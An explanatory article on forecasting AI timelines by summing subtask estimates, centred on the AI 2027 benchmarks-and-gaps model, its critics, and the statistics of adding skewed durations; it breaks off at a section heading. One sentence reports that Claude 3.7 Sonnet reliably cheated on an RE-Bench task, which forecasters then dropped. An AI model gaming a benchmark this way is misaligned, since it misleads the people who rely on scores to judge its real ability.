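# The reliability of AI timeline forecasts built from subtask estimates

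## How a timeline forecast is built from the durations of subtasks

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software without human help. Some forecasters survey experts, some extend a measured trend into the future, and some use decomposition, which means dividing a quantity into parts, estimating each part and recombining the results. To forecast a date this way, they list the steps between today's systems and the milestone, estimate how long each will take, and add up the durations. Decomposition is much older than AI forecasting. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) quotes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 called it "the spirit of decision analysis".

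Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will handle every bug report at a large software company, from the first complaint to the released fix. She identifies three steps, each of which can begin only when the previous one is complete. The system must learn to find its way around the company's whole codebase (6 months), then to fix faults for which nobody has written a test (10 months), then to do all this for less than an engineer costs (8 months). Her estimates add up to 24 months. On another day, without looking at her list, she guesses that the whole process will take 15 months.

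The 24 months are a *summed estimate*, the total of separate estimates for a task's parts. The 15 months are a *whole estimate*, a single direct estimate of the full duration. *Consistency* is agreement between the two when they concern the same quantity, and here they differ by nine months. Counting from January 2027, the same person with the same knowledge expects the milestone in January 2029 if she estimates the parts, or in April 2028 if she estimates the whole. This discrepancy is in the same direction as the segmentation effect, psychologists' finding that people allot more time to the parts of a task combined than to the whole.

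### Why forecasters divide a milestone

Most of the AI milestones that people care about have no precedent, so forecasters cannot look up how long they took before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda built on the opinions of a panel of experts, observes that earlier forecasters mostly tried to predict a general notion of machine intelligence, for which no measure of progress exists, and that most of them did badly. It gives chess as an exception. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could do this because people had recorded chess ratings for decades. Some parts of a distant milestone might have a similar measure, even though the milestone as a whole does not.

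People may also know more about the parts than they realise. MacGregor and Armstrong imagine asking someone for the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. The person would probably say "no idea", yet would reject both 100 million and a figure below 1,000. Dividing the problem is a way to use such scattered knowledge, provided the errors in the parts are smaller, relative to their size, than the error in a direct guess.

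The best-measured part of AI progress is probably the length of task that a system can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses this as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may need only ten minutes.

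One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) preferred time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, to other measures "purely because we have some base rates for it". The researcher estimated that it had doubled about every four months since 2024. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses a doubling time to forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon, counting a month as about 167 working hours. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or roughly 30 months at four months each.

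The calculation treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten, so the pace of progress measured on short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

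Only some steps in a forecast have even limited data behind them. The fullest AI example of the method is the AI 2027 model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Lifland and Jurkovic had better data on time horizons and falling costs than on the other steps, which they admit they estimated "much less rigorously". This considerably weakens the case for dividing a forecast into subtasks. If the steps without data are also long, the total rests mainly on guesswork, however good the figures for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that forecasters often divide their targets when uncertainty is high, but in 2020 they still listed how to do this effectively for AI as a question for future work.

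### From an end point to a date

A forecaster starts by defining the end point and the conditions under which the forecast holds. The definition must be specific enough for someone to judge later whether a system meets it, so "an AI that can program" is too vague. Lifland and Jurkovic's conditions are no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. A later forecast from the AI 2027 forecasters, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), is conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates will be too early for anyone who expects deliberate delay. If the definition or the conditions are loose, two forecasters who agree about how AI will develop can still give different dates because they interpret the question differently.

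The forecaster next lists the steps. Each one needs a defined end point, and in a simple sum each must begin where the last one ended. In the bug-report example, "fix faults for which nobody has written a test" has to mean fixing them across the whole codebase, or the forecaster will count part of the first step again in the second. Leaving out a step makes the total too short, and counting the same work twice makes it too long. Some forecasters add a final catch-all step for difficulties that nobody has thought of, which guards against omissions but requires another guess.

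Someone then has to estimate how long each step will take, which specialists call elicitation. They ask for more than a single number per step. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) aims to express what the expert knows as a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over all the values a quantity might take. *Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE stands for structured expert elicitation) collects advice that includes asking clear, well-defined questions in terms that match how experts express their knowledge. It also includes breaking up a variable to make the expert's task easier, so a single step can itself be decomposed.

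The median and the 80% interval are usually enough to describe an expert's distribution for how long a step will take. The expert considers the step equally likely to take more or less time than the *median*. The *80% interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the expert sees a one in ten chance that the step takes less time than the lower bound and a one in ten chance that it takes more than the upper bound.

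A forecaster might estimate that the first step has a median duration of 6 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 months. The upper bound is 12 months from the median and the lower bound only 4. Durations are often lopsided like this because a step can't take less than zero time but can take years. Forecasters therefore often use a *lognormal distribution*, which has a long tail of high values and whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under this distribution, the step is as likely to take more than three times its median as less than a third of it. The median also equals the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is the square root of their product, √(2 × 18) = 6. Using the ordinary midpoint of the interval as the median would give 10 months, well above the forecaster's estimate.

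The estimates that experts give can be informative and still share a bias. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which programmers forecast, before each task, how long it would take with and without AI help. Their forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But they expected AI to speed them up by 24% on average, and it slowed them down. Outside experts missed by more, with economists forecasting that AI would cut completion times by 39% and machine-learning experts forecasting 38%.

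This kind of bias does not cancel out when the forecaster adds the steps. If all three steps in the example take 20% longer than she thinks, the total goes from 24 months to almost 29. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, raises a more basic problem, which is that some topics have no experts whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction. Someone estimating how long AI will take to acquire an ability that no system has had may be in a worse position than the programmers, who had experience of similar tasks.

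The forecaster then combines the durations according to the order of the work. If the steps follow one another, their durations add up to 6 + 10 + 8 = 24 months. If they all start at the same time, the total is the duration of the longest step, which is 10 months. If the second and third steps can both start once the first is complete, the total is 6 + 10 = 16 months.

That last figure is close to the forecaster's direct guess of 15. Perhaps she pictured some overlap when she estimated the whole, but forgot it when she listed the steps. A summed estimate can differ from a direct estimate of the whole because they assume different amounts of overlap, even if they agree on how long each step takes. The typical mistakes in combining estimates are adding the durations of overlapping steps and adding medians as if they were fixed lengths. The second mistake generally gives the wrong median for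 the total when the durations are skewed.

The last step is to convert the total duration into a calendar date. The forecaster has to choose a start date. She also has to know whether she has been adding months of 167 working hours, which measure the size of a task, or calendar months, which measure how long people must wait. Some forecasters estimate their steps in months of progress at a past year's pace and then adjust for later changes in pace. A wrong start date, unit or pace shifts the forecast even if every duration is right. Lifland and Jurkovic found a bug in this part of their code that had moved their median date by about nine months, as much as the whole discrepancy in the bug-report example.

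### Agreement, accuracy and the benefit of dividing

People easily confuse three separate questions: whether the subtask estimates agree with the estimate for the whole task, whether either estimate is accurate, and whether dividing the task into subtasks improves the forecast.

Researchers can check on the day of the forecast whether the subtask estimates add up to the estimate for the whole project, provided that they collect the two independently. A questionnaire can easily undermine that independence. Scientists who fill in the survey form in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) give the total duration of a project they worked on and then the months spent on each major task, which must add up to the total. This rule suits the survey's purpose of learning how project time is divided among tasks, but because it forces the answers to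 agree, their agreement is no evidence that separate answers would have matched.

A forecast's accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known. To find out whether dividing an estimate into parts improves accuracy, researchers need to compare a group that does so with a group that estimates directly, using questions whose true answers the researchers know or will learn.

A forecast can be consistent and still be badly wrong. Suppose the forecaster notices her nine-month discrepancy, decides that she was too pessimistic about the steps, and trims them to 4, 6 and 5 months. They now add up to 15 months, which matches her direct guess. If the milestone then arrives after 30 months, both estimates miss by 15 months, whereas her original sum would have missed by 6. If it arrives after 15 months instead, her direct guess was right from the start, even though it disagreed with her original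 sum. She could tell from the discrepancy that at least one of her estimates was wrong, but not which one.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, make the same point with probabilities. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both figures to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the change makes it too high.

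They then tried several ways to repair the answers of a real AI forecaster, a language model with access to web search. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Two of the repairs removed every contradiction of the kinds they measured. Mathematically adjusting the answers to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved the score by about 3%, while using a language model with no training for the job made it about 4% worse. The largest improvement, about 9%, came from a model they had trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, though it left some contradictions in place.

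Consistency is still worth measuring. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some logical checks and very little for others. But a forecaster built to correct its own contradictions did better only on the checks it was optimised for, and was no better at predicting events. Good forecasters may be consistent because they understand the subject, in which case making a forecaster's numbers agree would not improve its understanding. Both studies tested probabilities from language models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to durations estimated by human experts.

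## Dividing an AI milestone into steps

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes what might happen if AI systems took over the leading AI company's programming in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic prepared its timelines forecast with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The forecast's end point is the *superhuman coder*. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

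Lifland and Jurkovic forecast this milestone in two ways. The simpler method extends the trend in time horizons. The other, the *benchmarks-and-gaps model*, starts from the predicted date when AI systems will reach a very high score on a test of research engineering, then adds seven *gaps*. Each gap is the time needed to get from one capability milestone to the next, harder one.

Lifland gives the benchmarks-and-gaps model significantly more weight because he thinks it useful to estimate the gaps explicitly. The simpler model still requires a guess at their combined effect. For example, he thinks a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about 6 months on real work, but he raises the requirement to 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. He does this because METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real work, and the people who set the human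 times on them were not the best available.

### RE-Bench and saturation

The test is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. A program scores each solution, and people have attempted the same tasks, so forecasters can compare an AI with humans who had a fixed number of hours. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. When Lifland and Jurkovic published, the best AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored roughly 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

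A benchmark is saturated when AI systems score close to the highest anyone can expect. Lifland and Jurkovic set the saturation level at 1.5. They averaged estimates of the highest possible score on each of the seven tasks, including the two they had dropped, to get 1.67, then went slightly lower to make sure the level was attainable. By their estimate, a score of 1.5 beats about 95% of the human attempts and roughly matches the average of the best human. The AI also has to reach this score without costing more than a person would.

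Even so, they didn't expect a system at this level to replace an engineer. They pictured agents that could sometimes work for hours with little help but needed substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. The gaps cover the progress still needed to replace an engineer.

The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best RE-Bench scores so far to estimate when the benchmark would saturate. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. A physicist who writes as titotal read the code and reported in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that the simulation doesn't use this curve. The forecasters entered the saturation dates themselves. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used one from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed"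 these dates.

titotal also objected to the curve itself, because the data could not show where the scores would level off. With an assumed ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI 2027 forecasters rejected most of the critique but conceded that they had combined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the model badly. The starting point looks like the best-measured part of the forecast, but its date is a judgement too.

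### Seven gaps in a fixed order

To cross the first gap after saturation, an AI must complete software projects that take a person about a month, with 80% reliability and at a person's cost and speed, given clear instructions and automated tests. To cross the next, it must do the same in a much larger codebase. Lifland and Jurkovic describe most of the later milestones as "same as above, but" or "same as above, except", followed by one added difficulty.

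This wording keeps the steps in order. An AI that can handle several interacting projects without tests can, by definition, handle one project without tests, so it can't reach the harder milestone first. The gap between the two may be close to zero if one new system reaches both, but it can't be negative, so forecasters can add the gaps together.

The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, with the 80% interval in brackets. The unit is a month of AI progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch's column combines the estimates of two forecasters.

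| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same in files with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same with only a vague description and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
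| Parallel projects | The same across several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The same on the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Everything else that a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
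| *Sum of the medians (arithmetic, not model output)* | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row is a simple sum. The model's results differ from it because the simulation samples each gap's duration from its full distribution, correlates the durations so that long ones tend to occur together, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

The two gaps with the best data, time horizon and cost-and-speed, make up 59% of Lifland's total and 67% of Jurkovic's, but only 35% of FutureSearch's. Nearly two-thirds of FutureSearch's forecast, the longest, therefore comes from gaps that the forecasters estimated mainly by judgement.

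Judgement also affects the estimate for the time-horizon gap. Lifland expects an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of 0.5 to 15 hours, and thinks the next milestone requires 8 to 1,000 hours. The medians of these ranges, about 2.7 and 89 hours, are five doublings apart. His median doubling time for this stretch is 3 months, so the gap should take about 15 months, close to the 18 months in his simulation. But he had initially estimated a doubling time of about 4.5 months from METR's data. He shortened it for several reasons, including the chance that the trend would accelerate, and combined these adjustments by intuition.

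The table also shows where the forecasters disagree, which their totals alone would not. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though its estimate for the time-horizon gap is shorter. Most of the difference comes from feedback loops (12 months), other gaps (9) and engineering complexity (8).

Some of the disagreement may come from the forecasters estimating a slightly different step from the one defined in the table. FutureSearch refers to a requirement of 100,000 lines of code in its reasoning for the engineering-complexity gap, but the published milestone is more than 500,000. Lifland also mentions 100,000 lines when he explains a later gap.

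### From evidence to a number

The feedback-loops gap is an example of a forecaster estimating a figure from thin evidence. On RE-Bench, an AI can request its score at any time. FutureSearch notes that AI agents did so about 25 or 37 times an hour, depending on the set-up, while human experts did so 3.4 times. Real projects rarely offer such quick and exact feedback, so an AI that relies on trying things and keeping what scores well may do much worse outside the benchmark.

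Lifland first guesses that AI systems would need an extra 1 to 18 months of progress to do equally well without the chance to make many attempts and keep the best. He then guesses that this progress covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he scales up the time to cover the full distance. Finally, he guesses that AI will already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance by the time it can complete massive coding projects, which leaves 10% to 50%. He uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and keeps the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seems "roughly right".

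The result is easy to check by treating each range as the 80% interval of a separate lognormal distribution. The median of a product of such quantities is the product of their medians:

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) = 4.24 × 6.32 × 0.224 = 6.0 months

The interval works out at 0.8 to 45 months, which matches o3-mini's answer. This calculation uses a multiplier of 2 to 20, because something that covers 5% of a distance has to be multiplied by 20 to cover all of it. Lifland's text gives the multiplier as 2 to 10, which would produce a median of 4.2 months and an interval of 0.7 to 27. The published estimate therefore seems to be the correct product of his guesses, with a slip in the write-up. Its upper bound is 56 times its lower bound.

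Jurkovic reasoned similarly. He estimated that being able to make many attempts is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and accounts for about a third of the full gap, which puts the full gap at 12 to 24 months. He expected earlier steps to cover half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. He also compared tidy and messy tasks in METR's data. Performance on messy tasks was 15 months behind for tasks shorter than an hour and 7 months behind for longer tasks. He considered the longer tasks more representative.

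Yet Jurkovic's median for the gap is 3 months, shorter than any of these figures, because the model takes the geometric mean of an interval's two bounds as its median. His upper bound was 18 months, and he extended the lower bound down to 0.5 months, partly because training on tasks that are easy to evaluate might carry over to other tasks. Allowing for such a short gap also lowered his median, and it is unclear whether he intended that. He does call the number "mostly an intuitive guess".

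### The error in the cost-and-speed gap

Lifland had good data for the cost-and-speed gap but reasoned from it incorrectly. He estimated a median of 6.9 months from figures on how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. In December 2025, he and Jurkovic added a correction to the forecast that acknowledges the error.

The milestone requires 30 times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times as fast. Lifland instead estimated how long it would take for AI to do a task 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply, and so counted one improvement twice. If a new model needs only a thirtieth as many steps to solve a problem, it finishes in a thirtieth of the time and at a thirtieth of the cost. That meets both of Lifland's conditions, but an hour of the model's work costs as much as before, so the company can still afford only the same number of agents.

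The corrected method converts the speed and number of agents into an equivalent number of ordinary agents working side by side. An agent that works 10 times as fast counts as 10², or 100, ordinary agents. Extra speed counts for more than extra agents because many agents can't easily share work that has to be done in order. By this measure, the superhuman coder requires 30 × 30² = 27,000 times as much labour.

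The estimated time to close the gap depends on the data used. In results from RE-Bench, AI became about 10 times more efficient in four months. This is equivalent to multiplying labour by 100 every four months, or by a million every year, so closing the gap takes log(27,000) / log(1,000,000) = 0.74 years. Price data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, imply a factor of only 60 every nine months, which raises the estimate to 1.87 years.

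The corrected estimates are about 9 and 22 months, both within Lifland's original interval of 1 to 48 months. Replacing the 6.9 months in his column with these estimates would raise his total from 42.5 months to about 44.5 or 58. The choice of data makes more difference than the mistake would have made on the RE-Bench figures. The error shows one advantage of dividing a forecast into steps, since a reader can find a mistake in a written step more easily than in a direct guess of the whole.

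### Skills that belong to more than one step

Milestones reached one after another can still share much of the same learning. An AI that manages month-long projects has probably learnt to notice some mistakes that no test would catch, a skill it also needs for working without feedback. A forecaster who estimates how long each milestone's skills take to learn from scratch, then adds the estimates, counts the shared learning twice.

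Lifland and Jurkovic try to avoid this by estimating only what will remain of each gap after AI has closed the earlier ones. For engineering complexity, Lifland judged that the larger codebases were equivalent to two doublings in size, each taking 3 months. He then cut this 6-month total to 3 months, because AI would handle larger codebases sooner if nothing else about the task became harder. He estimated only 1.4 months for parallel projects, because he expected an AI that had come this far to already have most of the skills it needed.

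The largest reduction is in the feedback-loops gap. Lifland's guesses give a median of 6 months for this gap, but they would give about 27 without his allowance for what AI will already have learnt. This 21-month reduction is about half the size of his 42.5-month total, and he cites no measurement to support it. If AI had covered only a quarter of the distance by then, the gap would be about 20 months.

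The gaps in the table depend on the order of the steps, so they don't measure how hard each skill is. The gap for parallel projects is short largely because it comes after those for engineering complexity and feedback loops. If it came first, it would be longer and the later gaps would be shorter. The total should be the same in any order, so forecasters can test their allowances for overlap by estimating the gaps again in a different order. If the new total is very different, at least one set of allowances must be wrong.

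### Steps missing from the list

A forecaster who leaves out a step may have no way of noticing. Randaly, a pseudonymous critic of AI 2027, argued that this has happened repeatedly in AI because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, and discover new gaps once AI closes the ones they listed. He saw no particular reason to accept AI 2027's list of seven gaps, and pointed out that it omits the ability to come up with new ideas.

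Lifland replied that this ability doesn't seem very necessary for superhuman coding, and that AI systems already have it to some extent. The definition supports him, since a superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The omission matters more to readers who treat the forecast as a date for automating AI research as a whole.

Lifland thought it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. But he agreed that chess should serve as a warning, because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Chess weakens his reply, since those people did not clearly see the gaps that would remain.

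The missing steps are also unlikely to be typical. AI companies can make the fastest progress on abilities they can measure, while the abilities that forecasters overlook tend to be hard to describe and therefore hard to measure. If so, the speed of progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to how long the missing steps will take. Lifland similarly reports that progress on neat, easily evaluated tasks has consistently surprised him, while the effect on real work has been smaller than he would have expected.

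In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman (2025) draws on his experience to describe what a list of abilities might miss. Newman co-founded Writely, which became Google Docs, and later Scalyr, whose software analysed large quantities of log data. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. Scalyr took roughly 100 person-years, and he thinks the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way. Its engineers had to look across a month of separate faults and recognise a pattern that one change would eliminate. After losing their largest customer, they also had to choose a new direction and pursue it for several years.

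Newman concludes from this that a large project doesn't divide neatly into tasks, because a programmer who finishes one part understands the rest better. Newman also concludes that experience with smaller projects doesn't necessarily teach the skills that larger ones demand. titotal made a similar point in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, suggesting that an amateur might manage a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience.

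The point about tasks weakens the benchmarks-and-gaps model less than it might seem to, because the model's steps are levels of ability, and the later ones already require an AI to complete whole projects across several codebases. Newman's point about experience is more serious, because the short gaps for parallel projects and specialisation depend on skills carrying over. In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI 2027 forecasters argue that skills do carry over. They say long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do, because long tasks all depend heavily on the ability to keep working towards a goal, so an AI that acquires this ability should move quickly to still longer tasks. Neither side has tested its claim on AI systems doing projects of this size.

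They also disagree about how large a project the AI must handle. Newman believes that software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of at least 100 person-years. Lifland roughly guesses that the time horizon will have reached about 6 months by the end of his list. A commenter on Newman's essay who has experience of language-model research wrote that the average project in that field lasts three or four months and even major ones rarely last longer than nine. If that is typical of AI companies, Newman's threshold is too high for a superhuman coder, though it may be right for software engineering in general.

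Lifland and Jurkovic did allow for omissions with an item called "other gaps", which they describe as covering unknown unknowns. It adds 5.5 months to Lifland's total, 3 to Jurkovic's and 14.7 to FutureSearch's. This partly answers Randaly, because it gives the missing steps some time and a long upper tail, but it may not give them enough. None of the forecasters expects all the missing steps together to take longer than the feedback-loops gap alone. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their figures, and FutureSearch's reasons repeat its text on feedback loops. Nobody tried to work out how much time earlier lists of this kind had left out, which would have been the obvious evidence.

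Newman's threshold gives a rough check on the item's size. Going from a time horizon of 6 months, or about 1,000 working hours, to 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours, takes 7.6 doublings. That is about 31 months at four months per doubling, or 53 at the seven months per doubling that METR measured over 2019–2025. FutureSearch's interval for other gaps, which extends to 58.8 months, includes both figures. Lifland gives only a 10% chance that these gaps take more than 30 months, and Jurkovic gives the same chance that they take more than 18. Someone who finds Newman persuasive could accept every named gap in their forecasts and still think their totals are years too short. Progress through the list may not settle the disagreement soon either, because Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025 that no existing benchmark could show when an AI had crossed any of the gaps.

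## Adding uncertain durations

A forecaster with a complete list of steps and a fair estimate of each can still get the total wrong, because the medians of the steps usually don't add up to the median of the total. Adding the means of the steps does give the mean of the total, where a mean is the average of the possible durations, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a project has two steps, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking 2 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. Each step has a median of 2 months and a mean of 6. If the steps are independent, both take 2 months only 36% of the time. Usually at least one takes 12, so the median total is 14 months, even though the two medians add up to 4. The mean total is 12 months, which is the sum of the two means.

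Suppose that whatever delays one step always delays the other. The project then has a 60% chance of taking 4 months and a 40% chance of taking 24 months. The median total is now 4 months, which matches the sum of the medians, and the mean is still 12 months.

The total duration is the sum of the steps in every possible future, so its mean is always the sum of the steps' means. A median is the middle duration when the futures are ranked from shortest to longest. The future in the middle for the first step may be among the longest for the second, so adding the two medians can combine durations from different futures. The rankings agree only if all the durations rise and fall together, which statisticians call comonotonicity. In that case, any percentile of the total is the sum of the same percentile of each step, as *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) sets out.

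Sums of percentiles can also be too high. Each step in the example has an 80th percentile of 12 months, so the two sum to 24, but the 80th percentile of the total is only 14 months if the steps are independent. The average of a duration's percentiles over all levels is its mean, so the summed percentiles and the total's true percentiles have the same average. Sums that are too high at some levels must therefore be too low at others. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025) uses this fact to prove that if the total's percentile does not exceed the summed percentiles at any level, the durations must always rise and fall together.

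For most real work, the sum of the medians underestimates the median total, because durations have a long upper tail. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a software project with 443 tasks. The developers finished 215 tasks faster than predicted and 196 more slowly, yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. A task predicted to take 30 hours runs over by 270 hours if it takes ten times as long, but saves only 27 if it takes a tenth of the time.

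### Lifland's six gaps

If a duration has a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from L to U, its median is √(L × U), and two more formulas give its mean:

σ = ln(U / L) / 2.563

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration, which measures how wide the distribution is. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.563 standard deviations apart. The mean exceeds the median by a factor that depends only on σ and grows very quickly as the interval widens.

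Six of the seven gaps in Lifland's forecast have this form; the exception is the time-horizon gap, which comes from a simulation. For feedback loops, with an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, σ = ln(56.25) / 2.563 = 1.57. The mean is therefore 6 × exp(1.24), or about 20.7 months. The table shows the same calculation for all six gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Its last column gives the distribution's most likely value, which is the median divided by exp(σ²).

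| Gap | 80% interval | Median | σ | Mean | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | 0.5–18 | 3.0 | 1.40 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Feedback loops | 0.8–45 | 6.0 | 1.57 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| Parallel projects | 0.5–4 | 1.4 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Specialisation | 0.5–6 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Cost and speed | 1–48 | 6.9 | 1.51 | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| Other gaps | 1–30 | 5.5 | 1.33 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
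| *Sum* | 4.3–151 | 24.5 | | 68 | 4 |

For the same six intervals, the medians add up to about 24.5 months and the means to about 68. The sum of the means is the mean of the total however the gaps depend on one another, but the sum of the medians may not be the median of the total. Even so, 68 months would make a poor central forecast. If all the gaps always fell at the same percentile of their distributions, for example, the total would be under 68 months about 77% of the time.

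The mean also depends heavily on the upper bounds, which have the least evidence behind them of any part of the estimates. Feedback loops and cost-and-speed account for 42 of the 68 months. If Lifland had set the upper bound for feedback loops at 90 months instead of 45, the gap's median would have risen only from 6 to 8.5 months, but its mean would have risen from about 21 months to 46. People are bad at judging such bounds. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an experiment in which students gave ranges that should have contained the actual time for a programming task in 98% of cases but did so in only 57%.

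A distribution with a heavier tail than the lognormal may have no finite mean to add. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) fitted such a distribution to a set of software estimates. The median task took exactly as long as its estimate, but the fitted distribution had an infinite mean because a few tasks were close to impossible. He warns that this is only one dataset, found online. AI forecasts have a similar problem, because even a small chance that a milestone never arrives makes its mean waiting time infinite. The median is still meaningful in that case, which is a good reason to forecast with medians, but the forecaster has to calculate the total's median from the full distributions.

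### The median total if the gaps are independent

If Lifland's six gaps moved in perfect step, every percentile would add, so the total would have a median of 24.5 months and an 80% interval of 4.3 to 151. If they were independent, the median would be considerably higher, but no simple formula gives it exactly. A common shortcut is the Fenton–Wilkinson method, which treats the total as lognormal and picks the lognormal distribution with the correct mean and variance. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

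The variance of each gap is its mean squared times (exp(σ²) − 1). Variances of independent quantities add, and here they come to about 10,000, which is a standard deviation of 100 months. The median of the matching lognormal is then

68 / √(1 + 10,000 / 68²) ≈ 38 months

This approximation is probably low. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables II* (2026) notes that matching a finite number of moments, such as the mean and variance, doesn't guarantee more accurate percentiles. Bernhardsson simulated three independent tasks, each with a median of 1 week and σ = 1, and found a median total of 3.98 weeks, close to the 3.9 that Fenton–Wilkinson gives. When he changed the σ values to 0.5, 1 and 2, the simulated median was 4.00 weeks, but Fenton–Wilkinson gives only 1.9. The task with σ = 2 inflates the variance so much that the median of the matching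 distribution is far too low.

*Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) describes an alternative, the Schwartz–Yeh method, which adds the durations two at a time and matches the mean and variance of the total's logarithm. A single extreme value affects the logarithm much less than the total itself. For Lifland's gaps, this method gives a median of about 47 months. Its estimate of about 4.8 weeks for Bernhardsson's uneven tasks errs in the opposite direction from Fenton–Wilkinson's, so the true median for six independent gaps is probably between 38 and 47 months, far above 24.5.

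### Gaps that tend to be long together

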